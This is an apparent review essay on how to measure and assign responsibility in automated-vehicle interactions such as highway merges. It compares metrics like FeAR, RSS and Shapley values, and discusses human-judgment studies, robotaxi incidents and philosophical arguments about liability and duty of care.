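Here λ sets how much courtesy matters. The comparison case could be a road without A, or one where A carries on as before. Suppose A's merge delays B by three seconds. Compared with a road without A, the full delay counts against A. But if A is already drifting into the lane, and carrying on would also delay B by three seconds, then compared with carrying on, none of it does. As with George and colleagues' default moves, the choice of comparison can determine whether A counts as rude.

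Remy and colleagues' objection to equating concern for others with responsibility applies here too. An engineer knows A's intended goals but has to guess B's. If B is about to slow down for an exit, A could merge without hindering B, but a courteous A may wait unnecessarily. These goals also combine safety with speed and comfort, so saving A a lot of time could offset a small increase in danger to B.

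The weight A gives to B's interests also doesn't depend on how the conflict arose. If braking is equally bad for B in both cases, then when A is set to 45°, it waits for the speeding driver just as it does for the ordinary one. Some people might prefer this because it avoids a dispute over fault at highway speed, but it also lets pushy drivers take advantage of the car.

### Scoring paths by people's reasons

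Both approaches so far combine several aims into one cost function, which can make a decision hard to explain. *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticises Geisslinger and colleagues' planner. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) summarises this criticism as a lack of transparency about how the planner's designers chose its principles and resolved conflicts between them.

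Suryana and colleagues start from the idea of meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the people it affects. These people can include policymakers as well as road users. Their method scores each candidate path T:

Score(T) = B(w) × Σ wᵢ × Σ αᵢₖ Fᵢₖ(T)

Fᵢₖ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the path satisfies person i's reason k, averaged over the length of the path. α is how important that reason is to the person, w is the weight given to the person, and B(w) is a balance function that penalises unequal weights.

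In the test scenario, the automated car is stuck behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h. Double solid lines prohibit overtaking, but nobody is coming the other way. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants enough space and doesn't want a car close behind for long. When these three parties' interests were weighted equally, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind the cyclist scored lowest.

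That result depends heavily on the scoring functions. With the constants that Suryana and colleagues chose, a car two metres on the wrong side of the line still scores 0.67 for legality, while a driver who has waited ten seconds beyond the limit of their patience scores only 0.14. Crossing the line briefly therefore lowers the score much less than waiting does. The researchers don't endorse the illegal manoeuvre, and they acknowledge that a police officer might treat legality as a yes-or-no question.

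The balance function is meant to stop engineers from ignoring anyone. It equals 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when someone has no weight. For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the formula gives about 0.40, although the paper prints 0.487. But the function depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same number. The merge shows the consequence:

| | Merge ahead | Wait |
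|---|---|---|
| A's passenger, who wants to get on | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B's driver, who doesn't want to brake | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Policymaker, who wants A to yield | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Score if the passenger's weight is 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| The same, after the balance function | 0.29 | 0.26 |

A waits when everyone has equal weight and merges when the passenger has most of the weight. The balance function lowers both scores in the second case, but A still merges. An engineer or a regulator can use the function to spot lopsided weights, but it can't protect B from weights that are already in use. The function affects A's choice only when a weight is exactly zero, because every path then scores zero and the method can't choose between them.

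Suryana and colleagues also raise, but don't model, the question of whether a car should stop fully at an empty junction. Suppose stopping scores 1 for the policymaker and 0.6 for the passenger, while rolling through slowly scores 0.5 and 1. With equal weights the car stops, because stopping scores 0.80 overall and rolling through scores 0.75. The car rolls through once the passenger's weight passes 56%, or 71% if the policymaker treats any failure to stop as a complete violation and scores it 0. Near these thresholds, small changes in weight reverse the decision, and Suryana and colleagues found similar abrupt changes in the cyclist case. They don't propose a way to choose the weights.

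The method can also run alongside an existing planner. In the companion work *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), the car looks for a new path when its current one no longer matches people's reasons. This might suit a long wait on the ramp, where A's passenger becomes more impatient while B's reasons stay the same. But the method gives B's reluctance to brake the same weight even if B was speeding, unless someone adds a reason that covers B's conduct.

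### Giving the reasons to a language model

Instead of writing a function for every reason, engineers could give the reasons to a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. Such a model can produce a sensible explanation that had no influence on its decision. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether adding reasons to the prompt changes the model's decision.

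They used the same cyclist problem, for which most of the experts in an earlier study had recommended overtaking despite the lines. The model saw a picture of the road and a description that included speeds and distances. Some prompts also listed 13 kinds of reason, such as safety, legality, efficiency and fairness, with instructions to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the rest. The table shows how often each model chose to overtake in 30 runs:

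| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, thinking step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, comparing both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

The reasons clearly affected the decisions of the two larger models. But every prompt contained either all 13 or none, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered, or whether the models weighed them as instructed.

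The researchers then told the largest model to compare both options, and varied the details of the situation in which a car approaches in the other lane. A statistical model fitted to its answers gave a 12% chance of overtaking when the approaching car was 1.7 seconds away, and 74% at 8.5 seconds. A vehicle waiting behind raised the 12% to 35%. Telling the largest model that the passenger was in a hurry lowered the 12% to 6%, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The time already spent behind the cyclist made no significant difference.

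The requested length of the explanation affected the model's decision more than it should have. When an approaching car was 8.5 seconds away, the model overtook in 28 of 30 runs with no length limit, and in none when limited to a few sentences. With no limit, it overtook on an empty road in only 23 of 30 runs. The difference between 28 and 23 could be chance, but an approaching car should have made the model less likely to overtake. Because the decision changed with the length of the explanation, it is hard to attribute it to the reasons the model gave.

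The method would also be too slow for the merge. The long answers took about 17 to 20 seconds and the short ones about 4 to 6 seconds, while A may reach the merge point in 2.5 seconds. A model like this could still review planned manoeuvres before engineers release the software. The GPT-4.1 models were out of date at the time of the test, and newer ones may respond differently. The researchers list merging as a situation still to be tested.

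### Making responsibility a cost

Another way to change the car's behaviour is to make it pay for being responsible. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, subtract an agent's responsibility for a bad outcome from its expected payoff:

Utility = expected payoff − λ × responsibility

In an example of this, two automated cars approach a junction in the snow. If neither stops, they crash. When they brake, car 1 fails to stop 20% of the time and car 2 fails 60% of the time. If both brake, they crash only if both fail to stop, which happens 12% of the time.

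Mu and Najib calculate responsibility with the Shapley value, the method that Niu and colleagues used for crashes. Suppose neither car brakes. If car 1 switches to braking first, the probability of a crash falls from 100% to 20%, a drop of 0.8. If it switches after car 2, the probability falls from 60% to 12%, a drop of 0.48. Car 1's responsibility is the average of the two drops, 0.64. The same calculation gives car 2 only 0.24, because its braking reduces the risk less. The two shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk of a crash even if both cars brake. Niu and colleagues would scale the shares to add up to 1, so the shares would no longer show how much of the risk was unavoidable.

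Suppose each car loses 3 points for braking and λ is 10, ignoring any points lost for the crash itself. If neither brakes, car 1 loses 6.4 points for its responsibility and car 2 loses 2.4, so car 1 is better off braking but car 2 isn't. Once car 1 brakes, car 2's responsibility for not braking falls to 0.08, and it loses only 0.8 points. Neither car can now gain by changing its behaviour alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium. The cars then crash 20% of the time, compared with 12% if both braked. Car 2 would brake only if λ were almost four times as high.

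In Mu and Najib's own solution, which uses different payoffs, car 1 brakes 42% of the time and car 2 brakes 62.5% of the time. These percentages are unreliable because the formulas behind them give both cars zero responsibility when neither brakes, which contradicts the responsibility values of 0.64 and 0.24.

At a snowy merge, an automated car A that counted responsibility this way would tend to wait if it could stop more reliably than car B. If B had the better brakes, A might merge and leave the braking to B, even though B had the right of way. A human driving B may not give responsibility any weight, in which case A can't rely on B to brake. The formula also favours drivers who are less able to stop. Someone with worn tyres has less responsibility because their braking does less good, so other cars have more reason to give way to them, unless the calculation goes back far enough to include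 the decision not to replace the tyres.

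## Do the metrics agree with human judgment?

Most people would probably blame a driver with worn tyres more, not less, for failing to stop, but that is a guess. Researchers often rely on similar guesses when they check a responsibility metric. Psychologists have compared their formulas for blame with ratings from dozens or hundreds of people, but engineers who build traffic metrics mostly test them on examples they chose and judged themselves. Published comparisons of traffic metrics with other people's ratings are hard to find.

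### Checks against the researchers' own intuition

The FeAR metric scores how many safe moves one road user takes away from another. In one example from George and colleagues (2025), a robot turns across a pedestrian's path and the pedestrian slows down. The robot scores 0.3 (assertive) and the pedestrian scores −0.1 (courteous). These scores match the researchers' intuition.

In another example, two agents are on crossing paths. One scores 0.1 (assertive) for slowing down and −0.2 (courteous) for speeding up, because speeding up clears the other's path sooner. George and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to blame whoever speeds up, but present the result as a more nuanced measurement. They may be right, since people can misjudge who is in whose way. But such examples can't test the metric if agreement with intuition counts in its favor and disagreement doesn't count against it.

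Some of the original metric's results are implausible. In *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that crosses the paths of seven pedestrians and hits four. The original metric assigns the robot no responsibility towards two of the people it hits. In both cases, another pedestrian was blocking the same moves as the robot, so those moves would have stayed blocked if only the robot had stopped.

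The new version stops several agents at once and assigns the robot responsibility towards all seven pedestrians. It also ranks the agents by assertiveness, and these rankings nearly match those from Shapley values (Kendall's τ of 0.93 to 1, where 1 means the same order). But both methods start from the same counts of safe moves, so their agreement doesn't show that people would accept either ranking.

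Probst and colleagues compared their metric with a ranking of their own. A simulated robot meets two walkers, Alice and Bob, and passes to the left of both, to the right of both, or between them. The researchers considered left best and between worst. The robot's average share of the work of avoiding a collision was 57% for left, 55% for right and 33% for between, which gives the same order. However, a random ordering of the three options would match one time in six, and the top two are only 2 percentage points apart. The researchers plan to study recordings of real pedestrians and then ask people what they expect of a robot.

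The learned shares of responsibility are in a similar position. Remy and colleagues judged their lane-swapping results by how intuitive the results looked. Their later test is only indirect, because a model could reproduce drivers' movements well and still assign responsibility in a way that most people would reject.

Niu and colleagues wanted to reduce the need for human experts in assigning responsibility. They demonstrated their method on three recreated crashes. Experts' verdicts would be an obvious check on the method, much like the police officers' verdicts on the simulated highway accidents.

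### Contribution and the feeling of responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a more thorough comparison, using a task unrelated to traffic. In two experiments, 90 students acted as quality inspectors. Each student saw a rectangle and judged from its length whether it represented an intact or a defective item. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed the output of an automatic classifier, which could also be wrong.

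Douer and Meyer calculate the student's responsibility as:

Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the student's decision and Y is the colour of the light. H(X) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the decision, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who can see the light. A student who always follows the light has a responsibility of 0, and one whose decisions are unrelated to it has a responsibility of 1. If the light is red half the time and the student follows it nine times in ten, H(X) is 1 and H(X|Y) is about 0.47, so the student's responsibility is 47%.

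This measures how far the decisions differ from the light, which isn't quite the same as how much the light influenced them. A skilled student who never looked at the light could still get a low score, because an accurate student and an accurate classifier usually reach the same answer.

The researchers predicted the responsibility of an ideal decision-maker, measured it from the students' decisions, and asked the students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7. The last two rows are from the second experiment:

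| Student | Classifier | Predicted | Measured | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate, but set to raise many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

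Measured responsibility correlates with predicted responsibility at r = 0.98 and with self-ratings at r = 0.94. Both correlations are very high, but each uses only six averages of 30 students, so they don't show how well the formula would predict any one student.

The correlation can also be high when the errors are large. Less accurate students with an accurate classifier should have had a responsibility of 12%, but they had 46% in one experiment and 43% in the other. They overestimated their own ability and would have done better to follow the classifier's light every time. The correlation stays high because the formula puts the conditions in nearly the right order.

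The self-ratings came from questions that asked how much the students had relied on the classifier and did not use the word "responsible". A separate question asked whether a person using the system remains responsible for the process. In the first experiment, less accurate students with the accurate classifier averaged 4.3 on this question and 2.5 on their own contribution. The questions are too different for a strict comparison, but the gap suggests that people can hold someone responsible for a process even when that person contributes little to it. Similarly, participants in a study by Beckers and colleagues blamed the driver of a partly automated car that gave almost no warning.

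George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator for *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. The car kept to 50 km/h and helped with the steering while the drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. In four trials the driver and the automation steered together, and in another four the automation gave up control when the driver turned the wheel. In each of these trials, the automation at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent a collision.

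After each trial, the drivers rated how responsible they felt for the driving, from 1 to 10. The researchers expected higher ratings from drivers who took over more often or moved the car further from the automation's intended path. They found no evidence of either relationship (p = 0.900 for takeovers and 0.769 for deviation from the path). The published slope for takeovers, 0.182, looks too large for its p-value, so one of these figures may be a misprint. With only 24 drivers, the study could have been too small to detect a modest effect.

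The drivers' duty may explain the result better than their actions do. The researchers told every driver to intervene when the automation behaved unsafely, so the drivers had the same duty in every trial, however much they steered. One driver said they knew they were responsible even when not in control. Another felt more responsible because they didn't trust the system, and a third felt less responsible when the steering wheel forced them into a move. In exploratory tests, drivers who steered harder felt more responsible when control passed back and forth, but the researchers ran many such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

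The two studies asked different questions, which may be why their results differ. Students could judge how much they had contributed, while drivers who rated how responsible they felt may have been thinking of their duty. Anyone validating a traffic metric against human judgment therefore has to decide whether people should rate cause, blame, duty or effort, because a metric could predict one of these well and fail on the others.

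### Can learned shares explain a crash?

Researchers also disagree about what the learned shares measure. Cosner and colleagues used theirs to analyse two crashes, although they called the analysis subjective. George and colleagues object that such models "cannot be used to ascribe responsibility to past interactions", because they don't explicitly consider what responsibility means in philosophy.

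FeAR measures how one driver's move changed another's options, while Cosner and colleagues measure whether a driver contributed as much to safety as drivers in that situation usually do. As with RSS, a driver can fall short of this standard without causing a crash, if normal driving wouldn't have prevented it either.

George and colleagues are therefore right that a learned share doesn't establish causation. But an investigator may also want to know whether a driver took the care that others usually take. Cosner and colleagues' method can provide evidence about that if the recorded habits reflect care for other drivers.

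The objection applies more strongly to Remy and colleagues' method, which estimates who gave up more of what they wanted. If neither driver gave way before a crash, there is no adjustment to divide between them. George and colleagues say that in the learned approach, the responsible agent is the one who departs most from its preferred path. That description fits Remy and colleagues' method better than Cosner and colleagues'.

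FeAR is too slow to calculate while driving, so George and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by training a faster model to reproduce FeAR's scores. That model would also learn FeAR's assumptions about what each driver should do, so whether it agreed with people would still depend on whether FeAR does.

### One merge, several answers

An invented example shows how far the methods can differ. Car A joins the highway at 20 metres per second, 40 metres ahead of car B, which has the right of way and is travelling at 30 metres per second. Both cars hold their speed, and B hits A four seconds later.

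With the values used earlier for human drivers, RSS requires a gap of 134 metres, so A joined much too close to B. But B also failed to respond properly. B would have needed only about 23 metres to slow to A's speed by reacting in one second and then braking at 4 m/s². Under RSS, both drivers are therefore at fault.

For FeAR, suppose A's merge reduces B's safe options from 100 to 40, compared with waiting on the ramp. Suppose also that B's decision to hold its speed leaves A with 30 options, compared with 50 if B had made room. For the learned shares, suppose A falls short of its required contribution by 1 unit when it crosses the line, and B falls short by 1.5 units just before the crash. These numbers are only illustrative, and the verdicts of onlookers are guesses based on the experiments about knowledge and intention:

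| Method | What the investigator assumes or considers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | B has the right of way | Both at fault |
| FeAR | A should wait and B may hold its speed | A scores 0.6, B scores 0 |
| FeAR | A may join and B should make room | A scores 0, B scores 0.4 |
| Learned shares | The moment A crosses the line | A falls short |
| Learned shares | The last second | B falls short |
| Onlookers | B's driver couldn't see A | Probably blame A more |
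| Onlookers | B's driver saw A and wanted to shut A out | Probably blame B more |

The cars move identically in every row. Changing the expected moves reverses the result for FeAR, and choosing a different moment reverses it for the learned shares. Onlookers may change their minds because of something the recording doesn't show. George and colleagues deliberately leave knowledge and motive out of FeAR, and suggest using it to select cases in which experts can then examine both.

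The methods would agree more in a clearer case. If A had joined only 12 metres ahead, B couldn't have braked in time. If B couldn't swerve either, RSS would find A at fault, FeAR would give A a score of 1 as long as A was supposed to wait, and most onlookers would probably blame A too. A metric can therefore look accurate if researchers test it only on obvious cases.

### How to test a metric against people

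A direct test would have people rate the same clips that the metrics score. Researchers could take 200 merges, many chosen because the metrics disagree about them, and stop each clip before the outcome so that seeing a crash doesn't lead people to assign more blame. People would rate each driver separately from 0 to 100. One group would rate how much each driver caused the conflict, another how much each was to blame, and a third how much each did to resolve it. FeAR's developers claim only to measure causal responsibility, so it would be unfair to reject the metric for failing to predict blame.

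The researchers would have to fix the metric's settings before seeing the ratings they want to predict. They could choose FeAR's expected moves or RSS's braking values using half the scenes, then test the metric on the other half. The test scenes should come from different ramps, because a metric tuned to drivers' habits at one ramp may fail at another. If FeAR fits the ratings only when someone chooses new expected moves for every scene, the fit comes mostly from those choices.

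Some clips should come in pairs that show the same merge with different signs, one requiring A to give way and the other requiring the two lanes to take turns. The cars would move identically in both clips, but the expected moves would differ, so FeAR's scores should differ too. If people's ratings of who caused the conflict shifted in the same direction as the scores, that would be good evidence for the metric.

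The results would also need a simple baseline for comparison, such as always holding the joining driver responsible. When Tsirtsis and colleagues tested their formula for the AI's responsibility, time in control predicted the average ratings better than the formula did. Researchers should report the average error in points as well as the correlation, because Douer and Meyer's formula reached r = 0.98 despite errors of more than 30 percentage points in two conditions.

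Researchers should then repeat the analysis for each rater, since a formula can predict the average rating well but fit almost no individual rater. Having people rate some clips twice would show how consistent each person is. If a person's two ratings of the same clip typically differ by 15 points, a metric that misses by 15 points may be about as good as possible for that person. If the person's ratings barely change but the metric misses by 30 points, the metric is leaving out something that matters to that person.

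Much of what such a test needs already exists, and the main thing missing is the human ratings. Probst et al., George et al. and Cosner et al. have all published their code, and the Boston driving recordings are public. FeAR would need some adaptation because its current version treats vehicles as points that can accelerate in any direction, so it may count sideways moves that no car could make.

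## Is human blame a good standard for an automated car?

Even a metric that matched those ratings perfectly could be a bad guide for an automated car. Drivers routinely do things they shouldn't, and onlookers who judge a crash fairly may know little about preventing crashes. An engineer who builds human judgment into a planner therefore needs a reason to think that using that judgment leads to good driving.

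### What drivers do and what they ought to do

In autumn 2016, Schneider, Sanatizadeh and colleagues (2019) watched 20 Milwaukee intersections on two-lane roads with speed limits of 25 or 30 mph. Drivers had 364 opportunities to yield to a pedestrian who wanted to cross, and yielded 60 times (16%). The law required them to stop every time (Streetsblog USA, *Most Milwaukee Drivers Don't Yield to Pedestrians at Crosswalks*, 2018).

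A predictor trained on these roads should expect drivers not to stop, since most don't. But it is a problem if an engineer uses the same recordings to learn what a driver owes a pedestrian. Cosner and colleagues' method sets a driver's duty at roughly the level that 99% of recorded drivers reach. They applied it only to vehicles, but at crossings where 84% of drivers don't yield, it would set almost no duty to yield.

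The result would also depend on where the recordings came from. At the best of the Milwaukee intersections, 60% of drivers yielded. Streetsblog USA's *Want Drivers to Stop at Crosswalks?* (2023) describes an experiment with more than 1,200 crossing attempts in four US states. In it, 75% of drivers yielded at crosswalks marked with only two white lines, but only when they were travelling at 20 mph. A car trained on slow streets could learn a stronger duty to yield than one trained on fast streets, where pedestrians are in more danger.

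Copying can also keep a bad habit going. In one week, Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars that didn't stop for him at a crosswalk in San Francisco. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Waymo told him its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Pedestrians who have learned that cars won't stop tend to wait at the kerb. A car that correctly predicts this could drive on, giving them another reason to wait next time.

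Asking people for verdicts should work better than recording their driving, because drivers often know they ought to stop even when they don't. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* (2025) separates what society believes drivers ought to do (normative expectations) from what people anticipate given past behaviour (empirical expectations). For example, people expect some drivers to be drunk, but still think drivers ought to be sober. Waymo bases its idea of good driving on normative expectations.

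In practice, driving habits can still affect whom people blame. Where drivers rarely stop for pedestrians, an onlooker may find it easier to imagine the pedestrian waiting than the driver braking, and so blame the pedestrian.

But automated cars should take some account of human driving habits, because other people rely on them. The safety researcher Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, imagines a robotaxi that brakes harder than people do, so drivers used to other humans keep hitting it from behind. One expert consulted for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) thought that automated cars should match the speed of surrounding traffic, whatever the posted limit, when following the rules rigidly would increase risk. The law leaves some room for this, since terms such as "due care" rely on drivers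 to use their discretion (Reed, 2021).

This defence works best when everyone affected benefits from the convention. If drivers at a ramp normally take turns, A and B are both safer when an automated car takes turns too. The defence is much weaker at the Milwaukee crossings, where drivers save time and pedestrians bear the risk. An automated car can also allow for a habit without adopting it, by slowing down early and gently for the pedestrian so that the driver behind has time to react, while still expecting the oncoming driver not to stop.

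People may also accept a driving habit in themselves but not in a machine. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a San Francisco resident admits to rolling through stop signs and doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo that comes to a full stop on an empty street. But she doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge when rolling through is safe.

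### A blameless car can still crash more often

Suppose the automated car is now B, which has the right of way, and A is squeezing in from the ramp. B can hold its speed or move over a lane. The figures are invented:

| | Hold speed | Move over |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crash | 2% | 0.5% |
| B's share of the responsibility for a crash | 10% | 80% |
| Chance × share | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Crashes in 10,000 such merges | 200 | 50 |

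If B holds its speed, a crash will mostly be A's fault, but if B moves over and hits a car in the next lane, the crash will mostly be B's fault. A planner that minimises the chance of a crash multiplied by B's share of the responsibility will hold B's speed, although this is four times as likely to end in a crash as moving over. It would move over only if B's share of the responsibility for a crash while holding its speed were above 20%.

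The multiplication causes the problem, because it makes a crash that is someone else's fault almost free. An engineer could instead count every crash in full and add a surcharge for responsibility:

Cost = chance of a crash × (1 + λ × B's share)

With λ at 1, the penalty is 2.2% for holding speed and 0.9% for moving over, so B moves over. B goes back to holding its speed only if λ is above 7.5.

A company can make the same mistake without any formula, by counting only the crashes that are its cars' fault. In Koopman's example, the robotaxi that people keep hitting from behind is never to blame but crashes twice as often as a human driver. He also describes a real crash in which one person in each vehicle was injured when a robotaxi turned across the path of a speeding car. The company put most of the blame on the speeding driver, but the turn was still a bad decision.

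Counting only at-fault crashes has some merit. If another driver hits a robotaxi that is waiting at a red light, the crash reveals little about how well the robotaxi drives. If every car were a robotaxi that was never at fault, there might be far fewer crashes, which is similar to what RSS is meant to achieve on a road where everyone follows its rules. But Koopman expects robotaxis to share the road with human drivers for at least another decade. He also warns that machine learning could get better at avoiding blame without reducing harm.

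He proposes two separate counts. One ignores fault and divides each death equally among the vehicles in the crash, so each car in a three-car crash with one death is assigned a third of it. This can seem unfair to a blameless car and too lenient on one at fault, but the totals match the number of people killed. The other count covers fault. Comparing the two would help show whether robotaxis have made the roads safer or only shifted the blame to human drivers.

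In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua (2017), denies that RSS is a way for manufacturers to escape liability. Under RSS, a car with a green light may not hit a car blocking the junction, and it may cross a solid line to avoid a collision. But it may not avoid one collision by causing another, even one that seems less severe. Shashua argues that the car's estimate of severity could be wrong, for example because it hasn't detected a baby in the other car. In the merge example, this rule could keep B in its lane.

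Shashua also mentions a possible variant in which whoever started the chain of events is responsible for all of it. B's share for moving over might then fall from 80% to 10%, and even the original formula would pick the safer option (0.05% against 0.2%). So part of the problem comes from blaming drivers for a failed attempt to avoid someone else's crash.

A simpler solution is to minimise harm first and use responsibility only to divide the risk that remains. *EU Commission Expert Group to advise on specific ethical issues* (Mladenović, 2021), a set of slides by a member of an EU expert group on driverless vehicles, lists reducing physical harm as the group's first recommendation. Under the harm-first rule, B would move over. If moving left or right carried the same 0.5% risk, but one direction endangered A and the other endangered a bystander, B would consider who had created the danger.

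If responsibility only decides between paths with exactly equal risk, it will almost never affect the car's choice, because two paths rarely carry exactly the same risk. Engineers would need to treat similar risks, such as 0.50% and 0.55%, as equal. That difference could mean five extra crashes in 10,000 merges, so in setting the margin, engineers would be deciding how much extra harm to accept for a fairer division of responsibility.

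Lower total harm isn't enough either. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists negligence and the transfer of risk between groups among the issues that a simple comparison with human drivers leaves out. For example, a fleet could halve total deaths but kill more cyclists. The EU group's report also calls for a fair distribution of risk and protection of vulnerable road users' rights, according to Robohub's *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles*. Koopman thinks robotaxis shouldn't have a high rate of negligent crashes even if total harm falls. On this view, responsibility also limits how carelessly the car itself may drive.

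### Should whoever created the danger bear more of the risk?

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, the philosopher Kauppinen argues that minimising harm shouldn't always come first. In one of his cases, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can't stop in time and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man named Sven is walking back to work. Steering towards Sven would endanger one person instead of three, but Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong because the students' recklessness created the danger and Sven did nothing to deserve being put at risk.

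He calls the students liable, meaning that they have lost their right not to bear this particular risk, but he doesn't claim that they deserve to be hit. People are liable only if they were in a position to know that they were creating a real risk, acted voluntarily, and could have done something else without an unreasonable burden. The underlying idea is that people should bear the consequences of the risks they take, but not of the risks other people take.

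This is stricter than a discount like the one in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, because for Kauppinen liability normally takes priority over the number of people at risk. Suppose anyone the truck hits has a 50% chance of dying. Staying on course would cause 1.5 deaths on average, and swerving would cause 0.5. A planner that considered only total risk, discounted for responsibility, would spare Sven only if each student's responsibility were above two-thirds.

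Kauppinen applies the same reasoning to the users of automated cars. Suppose a well-maintained car goes out of control and must either hit a sunbather in a park or take its user into a ravine. The user is slightly liable for choosing to travel in a machine that could do this, and the sunbather isn't liable. He suggests the car could choose between them at random, perhaps with a 4/5 chance of endangering the user.

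The philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argued that such users are unlucky, because they acted no differently from other users. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may free them from blame but doesn't remove their liability. His proposal also faces a practical obstacle. *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) expresses doubt that companies would comply with ethical restrictions that reduce their profits, and many customers would probably avoid a car that might choose to endanger them.

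Honest mistakes are harder to handle. In another of Kauppinen's cases, three marathon runners follow misleading signs off the closed route and jump over a barrier into traffic. They cause the danger just as the students did, but they couldn't have known about it, so they aren't liable. The driver should then endanger one bystander instead of the three runners. A metric such as FeAR, which by design ignores what people know, can't distinguish the runners from the students.

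An automated car would have to estimate whether a runner is reckless. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance, and a reckless runner's responsibility would be 0.8 and an innocent runner's would be 0. The runner's expected responsibility is then 0.56, so the planner counts only 44% of the risk to this person, even if the runner is innocent. Better cameras wouldn't solve this, because the misleading sign may be several streets away.

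Children raise a similar problem. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. She caused the danger in the ordinary sense, but a young child may not understand the risk well enough to be liable. If engineers left age out when calculating responsibility, as Geisslinger and colleagues do when calculating harm, the planner would treat the girl like a careless adult.

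Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl, and that its model predicts an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this comparison starts too late. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, so a careful driver would have been more cautious before the girl appeared.

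A rough calculation supports him. Steady braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would stop a car travelling at about 16 mph in the same distance. Real braking takes a moment to build up, and the girl was moving too, but driving only slightly slower might have prevented the collision. In this case, what the car should have done before she appeared matters much more than her share of the responsibility. The US regulator is also investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time.

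Geisslinger and colleagues accept that an algorithm will sometimes misjudge responsibility, but argue that this shouldn't stop engineers from including ethical considerations. Their argument seems most reasonable when the driving leaves little doubt about who is responsible, as when someone speeds through a red light for no apparent reason. Pedestrians' reasons are often invisible, so engineers could set their responsibility to zero and accept that some reckless people will benefit.

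Kauppinen suggests a different compromise, in which human drivers take control in areas where they are likely to meet many people, because humans are better at recognising recklessness. He accepts that this would probably cause more accidents overall. It would also require drivers to be ready to take over, which they often aren't after supervising the car for a long time.

### Can a machine deserve blame?

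Blame usually depends on what someone knew or should have known, and it isn't clear that an automated car knows anything in this sense. Punishing the car would achieve little, and its passengers may have had no control over it. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine does harm and there is nobody we could fairly punish.

People blame machines in experiments, but that doesn't make the blame appropriate. A blame score of 60 out of 100 for an automated car could mean at least three things. It could predict how angry the public would be, which matters to the manufacturer but is a poor guide to driving. It could measure how far the car fell short of good driving. Or it could reflect a judgment about the car's designers, in which case it shouldn't depend only on what the car did in the last few seconds.

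*Commentary on "Three Scenarios with Self-Driving Vehicles"* suggests a way around the problem. Besides asking who caused an outcome and who can fairly be blamed for it, we can ask what it is reasonable to demand of someone in a particular role. A machine can meet or fail such a demand without having a mind, just as a lift can meet or fail a requirement to hold its rated load.

In *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes proposes designing cars around this kind of forward-looking duty. US law already requires drivers to act reasonably, keep a lookout, and control their speed and movement. Engineers can turn these requirements into limits the car must satisfy before anything goes wrong, and they don't have to decide whether the car could deserve blame for breaking them.

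But they still have to decide what the duty requires. If they derive it from verdicts on human drivers, they may also copy excuses that a machine doesn't need. Suppose people don't blame a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react to a child, and an automated car can react in 0.5 seconds. A duty fitted to those verdicts would let the car wait another second, in which it would travel 7.6 metres at 17 mph. The duty should therefore depend on what the machine can do, but it shouldn't be weaker than the human standard where humans do better, such as in anticipating that children will run out near a school.

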